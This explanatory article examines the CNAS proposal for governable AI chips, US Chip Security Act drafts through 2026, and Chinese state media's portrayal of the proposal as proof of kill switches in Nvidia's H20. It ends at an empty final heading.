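# The "Secure, Governable Chips" report and the claim that it reveals a US kill switch in Nvidia chips

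## What did the report propose?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers on 8 January 2024. The report proposed security features for the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence, so that a manufacturer or a regulator could enforce US export controls on a chip after it had left the country. In August 2025 Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, presented the report as evidence that the United States builds back doors and remote shutdown into chips such as Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the US export limits of late 2023.

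"Secure, Governable Chips" is a proposal by three researchers and has no legal force. Fist and Withers worked at CNAS, and Aarne was a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which collaborated on the report (CNAS, 2024). CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the report isn't the think tank's official view either.

### Export controls and smuggling

An export license is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. Before 2018, US policy let American firms sell China a range of semiconductor products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed broad restrictions on sales of AI chips to China. A year later, it added certain consumer graphics chips to the restrictions and extended the license requirement to dozens more countries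 that it suspected of passing chips on to China.

Smugglers got around these rules easily. Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri describe one reported case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper CNAS published in December 2024, after the report. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving an exported chip to a user or country that its export license does not allow is called diversion. Exporters are supposed to prevent it by checking buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can create a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can need years to add it to the list.

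US officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has gone abroad, so they apply export controls to whole countries and whole classes of chip. This restricts many harmless buyers and gives foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted controls that could apply to some users and not others, and they thought these should be built into the chip itself.

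The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had already asked for ideas of this kind when it tightened the rules in October 2023. It requested proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and it suggested that chips with such features could be exempt from some of the controls. The CNAS report came out less than three months later. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a similar study ten days after that.

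The US has since loosened some of its rules and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse licenses for such sales, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case if the seller meets strict conditions (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, effective 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

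### How the chip would work

"Secure, Governable Chips" defines on-chip governance as secure mechanisms, built into chips or the hardware around them, that enforce or verify rules about how the chips are used. Its example architecture centers on a security module, a protected part of the chip, which the report proposes including on every high-performance data-center AI chip.

The module first checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, is genuine and up to date. If it isn't, the module blocks the chip from operating. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted this so that when someone found a security hole, users would have to install the repaired version. It would also give considerable power to whoever issues the firmware. Their summary opens by suggesting that a software update could deliver new export rules, and forced updates would make that possible.

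The module can also require an operating license, a renewable digital key without which the chip would stop working. This license is separate from an export license, although a regulator could tie one to the other. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically. They could decline to renew it if they found that the owner had acquired the chip in violation of export rules, or if the user refused to take part in a legally required check.

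The report gives only a sketch of this. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that relies on firmware and on security features already common in chips. His license is a small file holding a usage allowance, the number of the chip it is for and a number of its own. The regulator signs the file cryptographically, so that the chip can tell a real license from a forgery. The chip then runs through a loop:

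1. At start-up, or when the previous allowance has run out, the chip looks in its memory for a new license.
2. It checks that the license carries its own device number, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If the license passes, the chip records it as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. If there is no valid license, the chip reports an error and performs no computations.
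4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which is a little under eight days of running at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. A license could just as well expire on a set date.

The remaining piece is remote attestation, a cryptographic method that lets a distant party verify what hardware and software a chip is running. The chip collects information about itself and signs it with a private key that never leaves the device. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so anyone with access to the list can confirm that the information came from that particular chip and that nobody altered it on the way. The report's design relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of the processor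 that protects code and data from tampering, including by the chip's own user. A company can then make a claim about how much computation it spent training a model, or which dataset it used, and someone else can check it without seeing the model or the data.

Most of these parts resembled technology already used in commercial products. Google already used remote attestation to confirm that nobody had compromised the machines in its data centers, and iPhones use a security module to block unauthorized software. Intel sold server processors with some features switched off, which customers could turn on later for a one-time or usage-based fee. It has since abandoned the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who read the CNAS and RAND reports together, compared the whole approach to DRM,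 the technology that film and music companies use to stop copying.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company in a country allowed to buy US chips receives 1,000 of them on 1 March, each with a 90-day operating license. On 10 April inspectors visit the data center and find empty racks because someone has diverted the chips.

The regulator looks up the device numbers of the missing chips and marks them as ineligible for renewal. The chips, now in another country and perhaps offline, are sent no message and keep working for the new holder for another 50 days. When their licenses expire on 30 May, the security modules have no valid replacements and the chips stop. The new holder could not use a license for another chip, because the device number would not match, or reuse the old license.

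The holder could apply for new licenses, but would have to give the device numbers of chips the regulator already knows are missing.

### Is that a kill switch, or a back door?

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia's David Reber compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The operating license is a kill switch by this definition, since in the example a regulator in one country stops chips in another.

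The chips would stop working when their license expired, not when they received a secret signal. This mechanism is slower than the word "switch" suggests, but in one respect harder to escape. An owner could avoid a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but disconnecting it would not keep the license from expiring.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, whose working paper calls the operating license "offline licensing", wrote that it does not imply an "at-will remote shutdown capability" and that they did not advocate one. This is accurate to the extent that nobody can use the license to stop a chip before the license expires. But how much an expiring license differs from a kill switch depends entirely on how long each license lasts. The difference is considerable with a 90-day term and very small with a one-day term.

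Long license terms are more practical because a chip has to record each used license in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and Petrie guessed that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of the right kind. If each license used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out of weekly licenses in under two years. The system could instead require new permission from the regulator each time a chip starts, but that would make it more complicated. Petrie still wanted terms short enough for regulators to halt chips in an emergency. He envisaged regulators withholding licenses more broadly, not only from smuggled chips, if an AI system showed very dangerous capabilities.

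The report treats export controls as the near-term use of on-chip governance and international agreements on AI training as a later one. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) reported in Wired that Fist said one could design protocols that let a developer deploy a model only after it had passed a safety evaluation. Fist compared on-chip governance to the seismometers used to verify nuclear test treaties.

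A back door is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security and access or control it. The operating license would not be a back door, because it would be part of the chip's normal security and the chip's owner would know about it from the first renewal. Aarne, Fist and Withers write that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors' on ..." They preferred operating licenses together with verification that keeps the user's data private.

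People also use "back door" more loosely, to include access that is publicly known. The standard example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and that gave the government a way to read the messages it protected. Both CNAS, in the working paper, and NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* call that access a back door, although the government had announced it publicly. If the Clipper chip had a back door despite being public, then publicity alone can't rule out calling the operating license one. The license is still very different, because it need not reveal anything about what the chip is computing, whereas the Clipper chip exposed private messages.

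The phrase "does not require" in "Secure, Governable Chips" describes what engineers could build. It can't guarantee what a government would order or a company would ship. On monitoring, for example, Rohlf's summary of the approach assumed that a licensed chip would report its usage to whoever had granted the license. Such reporting would not be secret, but a customer might still object to it.

### What was missing in 2024

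Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features their design needed, and that current AI chips had some but not all of its components. They did not claim that a chip with the full architecture existed.

"Secure, Governable Chips" said that moderate development effort could probably fill the gaps in function, but that security would be harder. Companies do not generally design commercial protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler's customer would have. The report estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months, and up to four years, to harden the hardware adequately.

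How much protection against tampering a chip needs depends on who holds it. The report describes three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. (In security engineering, an "adversary" is anyone trying to defeat the mechanism, and could be an ordinary company dodging a regulation.) Where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves a permanent mark. This can deter holders who want to hide their cheating, but if a holder is willing to cheat openly, the chip itself must resist tampering.

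The authors therefore suggested a staged rollout:

- In the short term, firmware updates would put an early form of operating license on exported AI chips and link it to the terms of the export license. They saw this as an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.
- Tamper-evident hardware would come next.
- Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would make physical inspections less necessary.

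The first stage matters most to the later dispute because it would need no new hardware. Petrie estimated that development would take about three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. In the best case, he thought, firms could deploy it within a year, including on chips they had already sold. He called the estimate rough because the relevant details of the chips are not public. Existing owners would also have to install the update, and he suggested requiring this by law or making it a condition of buying more chips.

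The report proposed all of this for data-center chips. It said that limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips might be useful if the government brought those chips under export control, but that it would be preferable for manufacturers to make the two kinds of product more distinct.

Rohlf doubted that the scheme would hold against a state. The report's encouraging example was the iPhone's security module, which has stood up well to attack, but he argued that a government trying to get around export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. If breaking a chip meant extracting a unique key with custom equipment, an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. A software flaw common to all of them would let the attacker unlock the whole stock with little further work. He also noted that the mechanism protects nothing unless every chip of comparable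 power has it, because buyers will choose the ones that don't. "Secure, Governable Chips" acknowledged some of these problems and called for extensive testing before anyone relied on the mechanisms for controlled exports to China.

### What the authors asked Washington to do

The first recommendation in "Secure, Governable Chips" was an executive order creating an interagency working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to get on-chip governance mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-center AI chips. This is the report's most far-reaching request. The report added that the government need not use the features immediately after mandating them. The aim was flexibility in case AI became more dangerous, but a foreign buyer could just as reasonably read this as describing a dormant control that Washington might activate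 later.

The second recommendation was meant to give chip companies a reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department would offer "advance export market commitments", promises of future access to foreign markets for firms that built specified security features into their controlled products. The idea was modeled on the advance purchase guarantees that governments have used to encourage vaccine development, but the reward would be permission to sell, at no cost to the taxpayer. For example, the department might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or might relax its presumption against licenses for lower-risk customers in China. Some Chinese companies could then have bought more American chips than the rules allowed at the time, provided the chips were governable.

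The other recommendations were more routine. NIST would help fund and coordinate research outside the chip firms, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures. The Commerce Department would grant export licenses more flexibly according to a chip's security features, and the Department of Homeland Security would pay outsiders to find flaws in those features. Diplomats would seek common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the supply chain. Chip firms would start work early. "Secure, Governable Chips" also noted that the scheme would need a way to track who owned each chip, and inspections where tampering was a concern.

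In the December 2024 working paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri continued to develop the idea under the name "hardware-enabled mechanisms". They prioritized location verification, meaning any method of checking where an exported chip is, because they thought companies could implement it immediately. They left the operating license for further research, but suggested that issuing one could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies, so that no party could grant it alone.

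## Did US lawmakers put the report's ideas into their bills?

Lawmakers adopted some of the report's ideas but left out the operating license. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported AI chips and to study stronger measures, including ways to change how a smuggled chip works. Later drafts dropped the reference to changing how chips work and allowed data center inspections in place of signals from the chip. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any version.

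None of the texts discussed below cites "Secure, Governable Chips". The report and the bill are linked by shared ideas and through people, mainly Tim Fist. By May 2025 he had moved to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, and he explained location verification in the news story that announced the legislation.

### Foster's two aims

That story was Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025). The lawmaker was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips. He wanted regulators to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips to make sure they were where their export licenses allowed, and one for preventing chips from booting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

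The second aim resembles the report's operating license. Foster said this aim would be technically harder than tracking, but that it was time to start discussing both with chipmakers.

Fist's comments to Reuters were about tracking. He said it would give only a country-level location, but that this was far more information than BIS had. The bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas, he said. Location verification would let it separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look.

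### How timing locates a chip

Foster's tracking would rely on the time a signal takes to travel between a chip and a secure server at a known place. Light moves through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and no message can go faster than that along the cable. The check could work like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
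3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km of fiber round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

For example, a server in Singapore could check a chip that its exporter sold to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km away. A 10-millisecond reply would be consistent with the chip being in Kuala Lumpur. It would also rule out the chip having been smuggled to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

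A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to compute its signature can all make it look farther away than it is. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. This is why Fist spoke of sorting chips for investigation and not of catching smugglers outright. Servers in more places would narrow the area where the chip could be.

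A smuggler could also cheat by extracting the chip's private key and answering from a machine near the server, or could unplug the chip from the network.

Location verification doesn't disable chips. The server receives a signed number and a time, and the chip keeps working even if its reply is late or never arrives. If a smuggler unplugs the chip, the authorities learn that it has stopped responding and can send an inspector. Under an operating license, by contrast, a chip that stayed offline would eventually stop working.

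Location tracking and remote shutdown could be combined, however. A regulator could refuse to renew the operating license of any chip that failed a location check, which would make the check part of a kill switch. Geofencing could also make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. So whether a tracking law leads to remote shutdown depends on what else the law requires or allows.

### The bills of May 2025

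Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives a week later, with Foster as a co-lead. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the House bill had eight sponsors from both parties, including the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China.

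The two texts had nearly identical requirements. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. License holders would have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

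Foster's second aim did not become a requirement. Instead, the Secretary would have to assess, within a year, additional mechanisms that chips might need. The assessment would cover methods for preventing tampering and for verifying a chip's workload (what it is computing), as well as "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

This arrangement is closer to the CNAS working paper of December 2024, which also put location verification first, than to the original report. Workload verification resembles the report's use of remote attestation to check claims about how a company trained a model. Both bills also raised the possibility of looser export controls for chips with the new mechanisms, as the report had proposed. These similarities don't prove that the sponsors got the ideas from CNAS. Foster knew enough about chips to think of some of them himself, and BIS had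 been asking the public for technical solutions since 2023.

### Did the functionality clause allow a kill switch?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argued that the clause on modifying functionality could lead to a kill switch. The text supports this, because disabling a chip is an obvious way to modify its functionality. Under the bills, if the Secretary judged any of the additional mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary "shall" require them on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment, without another vote in Congress. A remote shutdown feature could therefore have become compulsory about three years after the bill became law.

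The clause covered only illicitly acquired chips, but lawful buyers would have received chips with the feature too. Nobody knows at the time of export which chips a smuggler will later divert, so a manufacturer would have to build the feature into all of them. The assessment's purposes were also broad, including any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate.

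The bills of May 2025 allowed for a kill switch but did not require one. The Secretary could have decided that no further mechanism was appropriate. "Modify the functionality" could also have meant something milder than a shutdown, such as making a smuggled chip run more slowly. The assessment had to cover each method's cost, effect on performance and potential to introduce new vulnerabilities, any of which could have counted against a kill switch.

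### When the kill-switch wording appeared

The first draft to mention kill switches appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025. An "ANS", or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. According to this draft, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

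China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. If the date in the heading is right, someone in the House wrote the wording about two weeks earlier, so it can't have been a response to the summons. But the heading is the only evidence for the July date, and the file seems to have reached the House Rules Committee's website only in late August.

The draft had not replaced the bills by 31 July. The Chip Security Act as introduced still contained the functionality clause and had no wording about kill switches. A Chinese official who read it that day would have had reason to think that Washington was considering remote shutdown for future chips, but the bill contained nothing about what was already in the H20.

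The July draft is a marked-up copy in which old and new words run together, but its renumbering suggests that the drafters were deleting the functionality clause. The clean version of 29 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), omits both that clause and workload verification. Both drafts list several acceptable kinds of "chip security mechanism", some of which need no signal from the chip. On 28 June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

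| Text | What exported chips would need | Study of ways to modify a smuggled chip's functionality | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills of May 2025 | Location verification, within 180 days | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Draft headed 15 July 2025 | Location verification by one of several methods, within a year | Apparently deleted | Nothing directs the Secretary to require one |
| Draft of 29 August 2025 | Location verification by one of several methods, within a year | No | Nothing requires the Secretary to require one |
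| Amendment of 28 June 2026 | A way to verify whether the chip has been diverted, within a year | No | Nothing directs the Secretary to require one |

Under the June 2026 amendment, an exporter might satisfy the law in any of four ways, depending on what the Secretary chose to require:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved data center;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another entity the Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
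- location checks by timed signals to a trusted server;
- some other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The first two are traditional stock control. The requirements could differ by region and by buyer, which was one of the original aims of "Secure, Governable Chips". The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so a firmware update could be enough. The requirement does not include the tamper-proof chips that the report recommended for the long term.

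### Does the bill forbid a kill switch?

In the June 2026 version of the bill, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. Supporters have described this wording as a prohibition, but it only means that officials can't read the section as an order to require one. It doesn't take away any power the Secretary has to do so. A prohibition would read "The Secretary may not require a kill switch".

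The Secretary might find such a power in the amendment. It calls for an assessment of possible enhancements within two years, which must cover "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use of the chips. Making chips shut down for unauthorized users would fit that description. The Secretary "may" then require the enhancements that the assessment identifies. Because this power is optional, a provision that does not direct the Secretary to do anything does not obviously limit it.

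A kill switch requirement might also come from existing export law. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it would not settle whether that act supports an order to install kill switches. It also does not stop manufacturers from building in a shutdown feature on their own initiative.

Still, under this wording, an official who wanted to require a kill switch could not claim that Congress had ordered one, and opponents could cite the wording as a sign that Congress had not wanted one. The rest of the text has also moved away from a kill switch. The May 2025 bills aimed to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, while the corresponding aim in the amendment is to detect illegal diversion, which a kill switch would not help to do. The purposes of the assessment no longer include the broad reference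 to any national security or foreign policy objective, and the Secretary would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

A kill-switch requirement is therefore much less likely under the June 2026 text than under the original bills, though the text doesn't rule it out.

### The bill's progress up to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, criticized that version for being too weak rather than for risking a kill switch. Rehman argued that inspections should be random because a data center that knows the schedule can move chips before the auditors arrive. The deadlines were also much longer than in the original bills. The revised bill allowed two years to assess further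 mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so stronger measures might not be required until four years after the bill became law.

Huizenga's June amendment loosened the text again. It required security mechanisms to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable" as in the committee's version. The final rule "may", but no longer must, include a duty to report chips that fail a check. The Secretary could also waive requirements that put an undue burden on American competitiveness, subject to further conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress.

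Lawmakers then focused on the defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress passes one every year. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July they were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to it. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's trade association opposed the tracking requirements, saying they might not be feasible.

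The plan was not certain to work. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep another chip bill out of that year's defense package. But in November 2026 a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the bills new momentum, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

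On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to unnamed people cited in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. They said that negotiators had made only minor changes to the bills and that the text of the defense package would come out within days. The newspaper said the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the bill seems to have kept the choice of methods. Both houses still had to pass the defense bill, and the White House could still press for changes.

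## How did Chinese officials and state media use the report?

When Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, they cited unnamed American experts, not "Secure, Governable Chips". Yuyuan Tantian brought the report into the dispute ten days later. Its article described much of the proposal correctly, but presented it as a US government design and hinted that the H20 might already contain it.

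### The warning and the summons

The US government had blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build back doors into chips, devices and software. According to the partial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the ministry said a manufacturer could send a signal that turned on a camera or microphone, or that made a device collect data and send it back. The ministry also warned about remote maintenance functions that hackers could exploit and back doors that arrive through updates, according to Chinascope (2025), a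 site that summarizes Chinese-language news. The ministry urged organizations that handle classified information to use domestic chips and operating systems. The translated passages are about spying and don't mention Nvidia or remote shutdown.

In the same week, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" gave Chinese readers a fair reason to ask what location information Nvidia's chips could already reveal. Geopolitechs thought American plans for location verification were the CAC's key reason for stepping in.

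The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain the security risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs expected Nvidia to be fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) even if the CAC found violations of the laws it had invoked.

The greater danger to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC began reviewing Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Customers knew what had happened to Micron, although the CAC had not announced a review of Nvidia.

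### Who were the "US experts"?

The CAC's statement contained one claim about remote shutdown. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the CAC as saying American AI experts had disclosed that the "'tracking and positioning' and 'remote shutdown' technologies of Nvidia chips have matured."

Some English-language reports made the CAC's claim stronger. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted a news story in which the CAC said that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology." That would mean the features are in the chips. Ma Jun and Wu Yan (2025) repeated the Chinese phrase, 技术已成熟 ("the technology is already mature"), in an article in the state-run Global Times whose title means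 roughly "Beware: there are many ways to install back doors in chips". A technology can be mature without being in a given product.

The CAC put the sentence about mature technology between a statement that serious security problems had been exposed in Nvidia's chips and the demand that Nvidia explain the H20's back-door risks. A reader could easily conclude that the H20 had a remote shutdown feature, although the CAC did not say so explicitly.

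The experts' identity is not established. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the German technology site heise called it unclear whom the CAC meant and said it knew of no confirmation that such technology existed in mature form.

The CAC may have meant Bill Foster, the congressman behind the House chip-tracking plan. It mentioned US lawmakers separately, which makes this less likely. But Foster has the expertise, and Yuyuan Tantian later attributed almost the same claim to him, that the relevant technology was mature and entirely feasible.

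The CAC may instead have meant the report's three authors, though nothing in its statement points to them in particular. "Secure, Governable Chips" named Nvidia among the companies whose chips already had many of the features that on-chip governance would need. That is a much weaker claim than saying remote shutdown was mature, and the report also said that the security of these features needed years of work.

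### "Nvidia, how can I trust you?"

People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary under that title after the summons, Macao News reported. Nvidia had by then denied that its chips had back doors. In China Daily, Ma's *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (2025) cited experts who said that the summons was in line with global practice and that the risks, "if validated", would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's business. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) also described the security risks as alleged.

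Other commentators put the burden of proof on Nvidia. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said that the company's denial lacked technical evidence and that building trust would require audits, code reviews or third-party checks. Another expert, Guo Tao, described Nvidia's problem as one of "proving innocence" when outsiders can't inspect the design, according to Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* (2025). Both had a point, but outsiders can't rule out a back door in nearly every complex chip with a secret design, and that is not evidence that this one has a back door.

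### The Yuyuan Tantian article

Yuyuan Tantian published its article on WeChat on Sunday 10 August. Futu, a brokerage, published a machine translation on its news site as Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The quotations below come from that translation, so small differences in wording may be the software's and not Yuyuan Tantian's. For example, the report's title appears as "Secure, Controllable Chips".

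Yuyuan Tantian begins its article with the Clipper chip and Foster's bill. It writes that the bill would make the Commerce Department require back doors in export-controlled chips, and that Foster wanted both tracking and remote shutdown. Apart from the term "back doors", this is a fair summary of Foster's aims, but the bill as introduced required only tracking.

The article then turns to ways in which someone could sabotage an H20:

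- **A hidden circuit.** Someone adds a circuit to the part of the chip that manages power. When the chip has run for a set time, or reaches a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit cuts the power or makes the voltage unstable.
- **Altered start-up firmware.** The chip checks its location or authorization status when it starts. If the check fails, it refuses to run, or runs with less performance.
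- **A software update.** Users who want the latest features of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have to install new software, and an update could carry the instruction that activates a back door.

Yuyuan Tantian's simplest example is a hidden circuit that would switch off chips in China after they had run for 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use. The example is Yuyuan Tantian's own hypothetical and does not come from the CNAS proposal. Yuyuan Tantian did not report that it had examined an H20 or that any had shut down.

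The 500-hour timer, like an operating license, would stop a chip without anyone sending it a signal. But the timer would be secret, and the owner could not extend it.

The altered firmware is closer to what CNAS described, since the report's security module would also check whether a chip is authorized and block it from operating if it isn't. The two again differ in whether the owner knows about the check.

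### The article and the report, claim by claim

Yuyuan Tantian then said the United States would do all this through on-chip governance, and cited the CNAS report.

| Yuyuan Tantian's claim | What Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| If the manufacturer detects a violation, it stops issuing licenses and the chip becomes unusable | The chip depends on "a periodically renewed license key from the manufacturer (or a regulator)" | Close, but the chip would run until its current license expired |
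| Many chips, including advanced AI chips, already have many of the necessary functions | "Much of the required functionality" is "already widely deployed on various chips" | Accurate |
| The US and its allies control the supply chain and can coordinate to get the hardware built in | "Only a small number of countries would need to coordinate" | Close |
| Washington could relax restrictions for "low-risk Chinese customers" | It could relax its presumption of denial for "lower-risk customers in China" | Close |
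| The US "systematically designed" the mechanism | Three researchers sketched an example and asked the government to set up a working group | Wrong |
| Companies would earn easier exports by installing "backdoors" | Companies would earn them by implementing "a specific set of security features" | Wrong about the report's terms |
| In light of all this, the H20's export approval "raises significant concerns" | Easier exports were a suggestion for future policy | Unsupported |

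BIS's request for proposals shows that the US government was interested in on-chip governance. But Yuyuan Tantian described the proposed working group as part of a mechanism that the United States had already designed. Chinese readers could not have known from this description that the government had not adopted the plan.

Yuyuan Tantian used "back door" for both the sabotage circuit and the operating license, which made an open proposal look like evidence of secret sabotage. The sabotage circuit is a back door in the strict sense, because it is hidden. The operating license could be called a back door in the looser sense that covers the Clipper chip, but it was proposed publicly in "Secure, Governable Chips". "Secure, Governable Chips" also says that its scheme does not require back doors, a sentence the Yuyuan Tantian article left out.

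The hint about the H20 is the weakest part of the argument. The report suggested rewarding chip companies with access to foreign markets, but the article contains no evidence that this had anything to do with the United States restoring Nvidia's access to China in July 2025. There were other public explanations. According to Asia Times, the H20 was part of a trade bargain in June in which China agreed to resume shipments of rare earth minerals. Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick said that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could curb the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

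The timing does not support the theory either. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the export limits of late 2023, and the report came out in January 2024, so the report probably did not influence the chip's hardware. Nvidia could in principle have added an operating license later through firmware, but Yuyuan Tantian did not allege this.

### What the article left out

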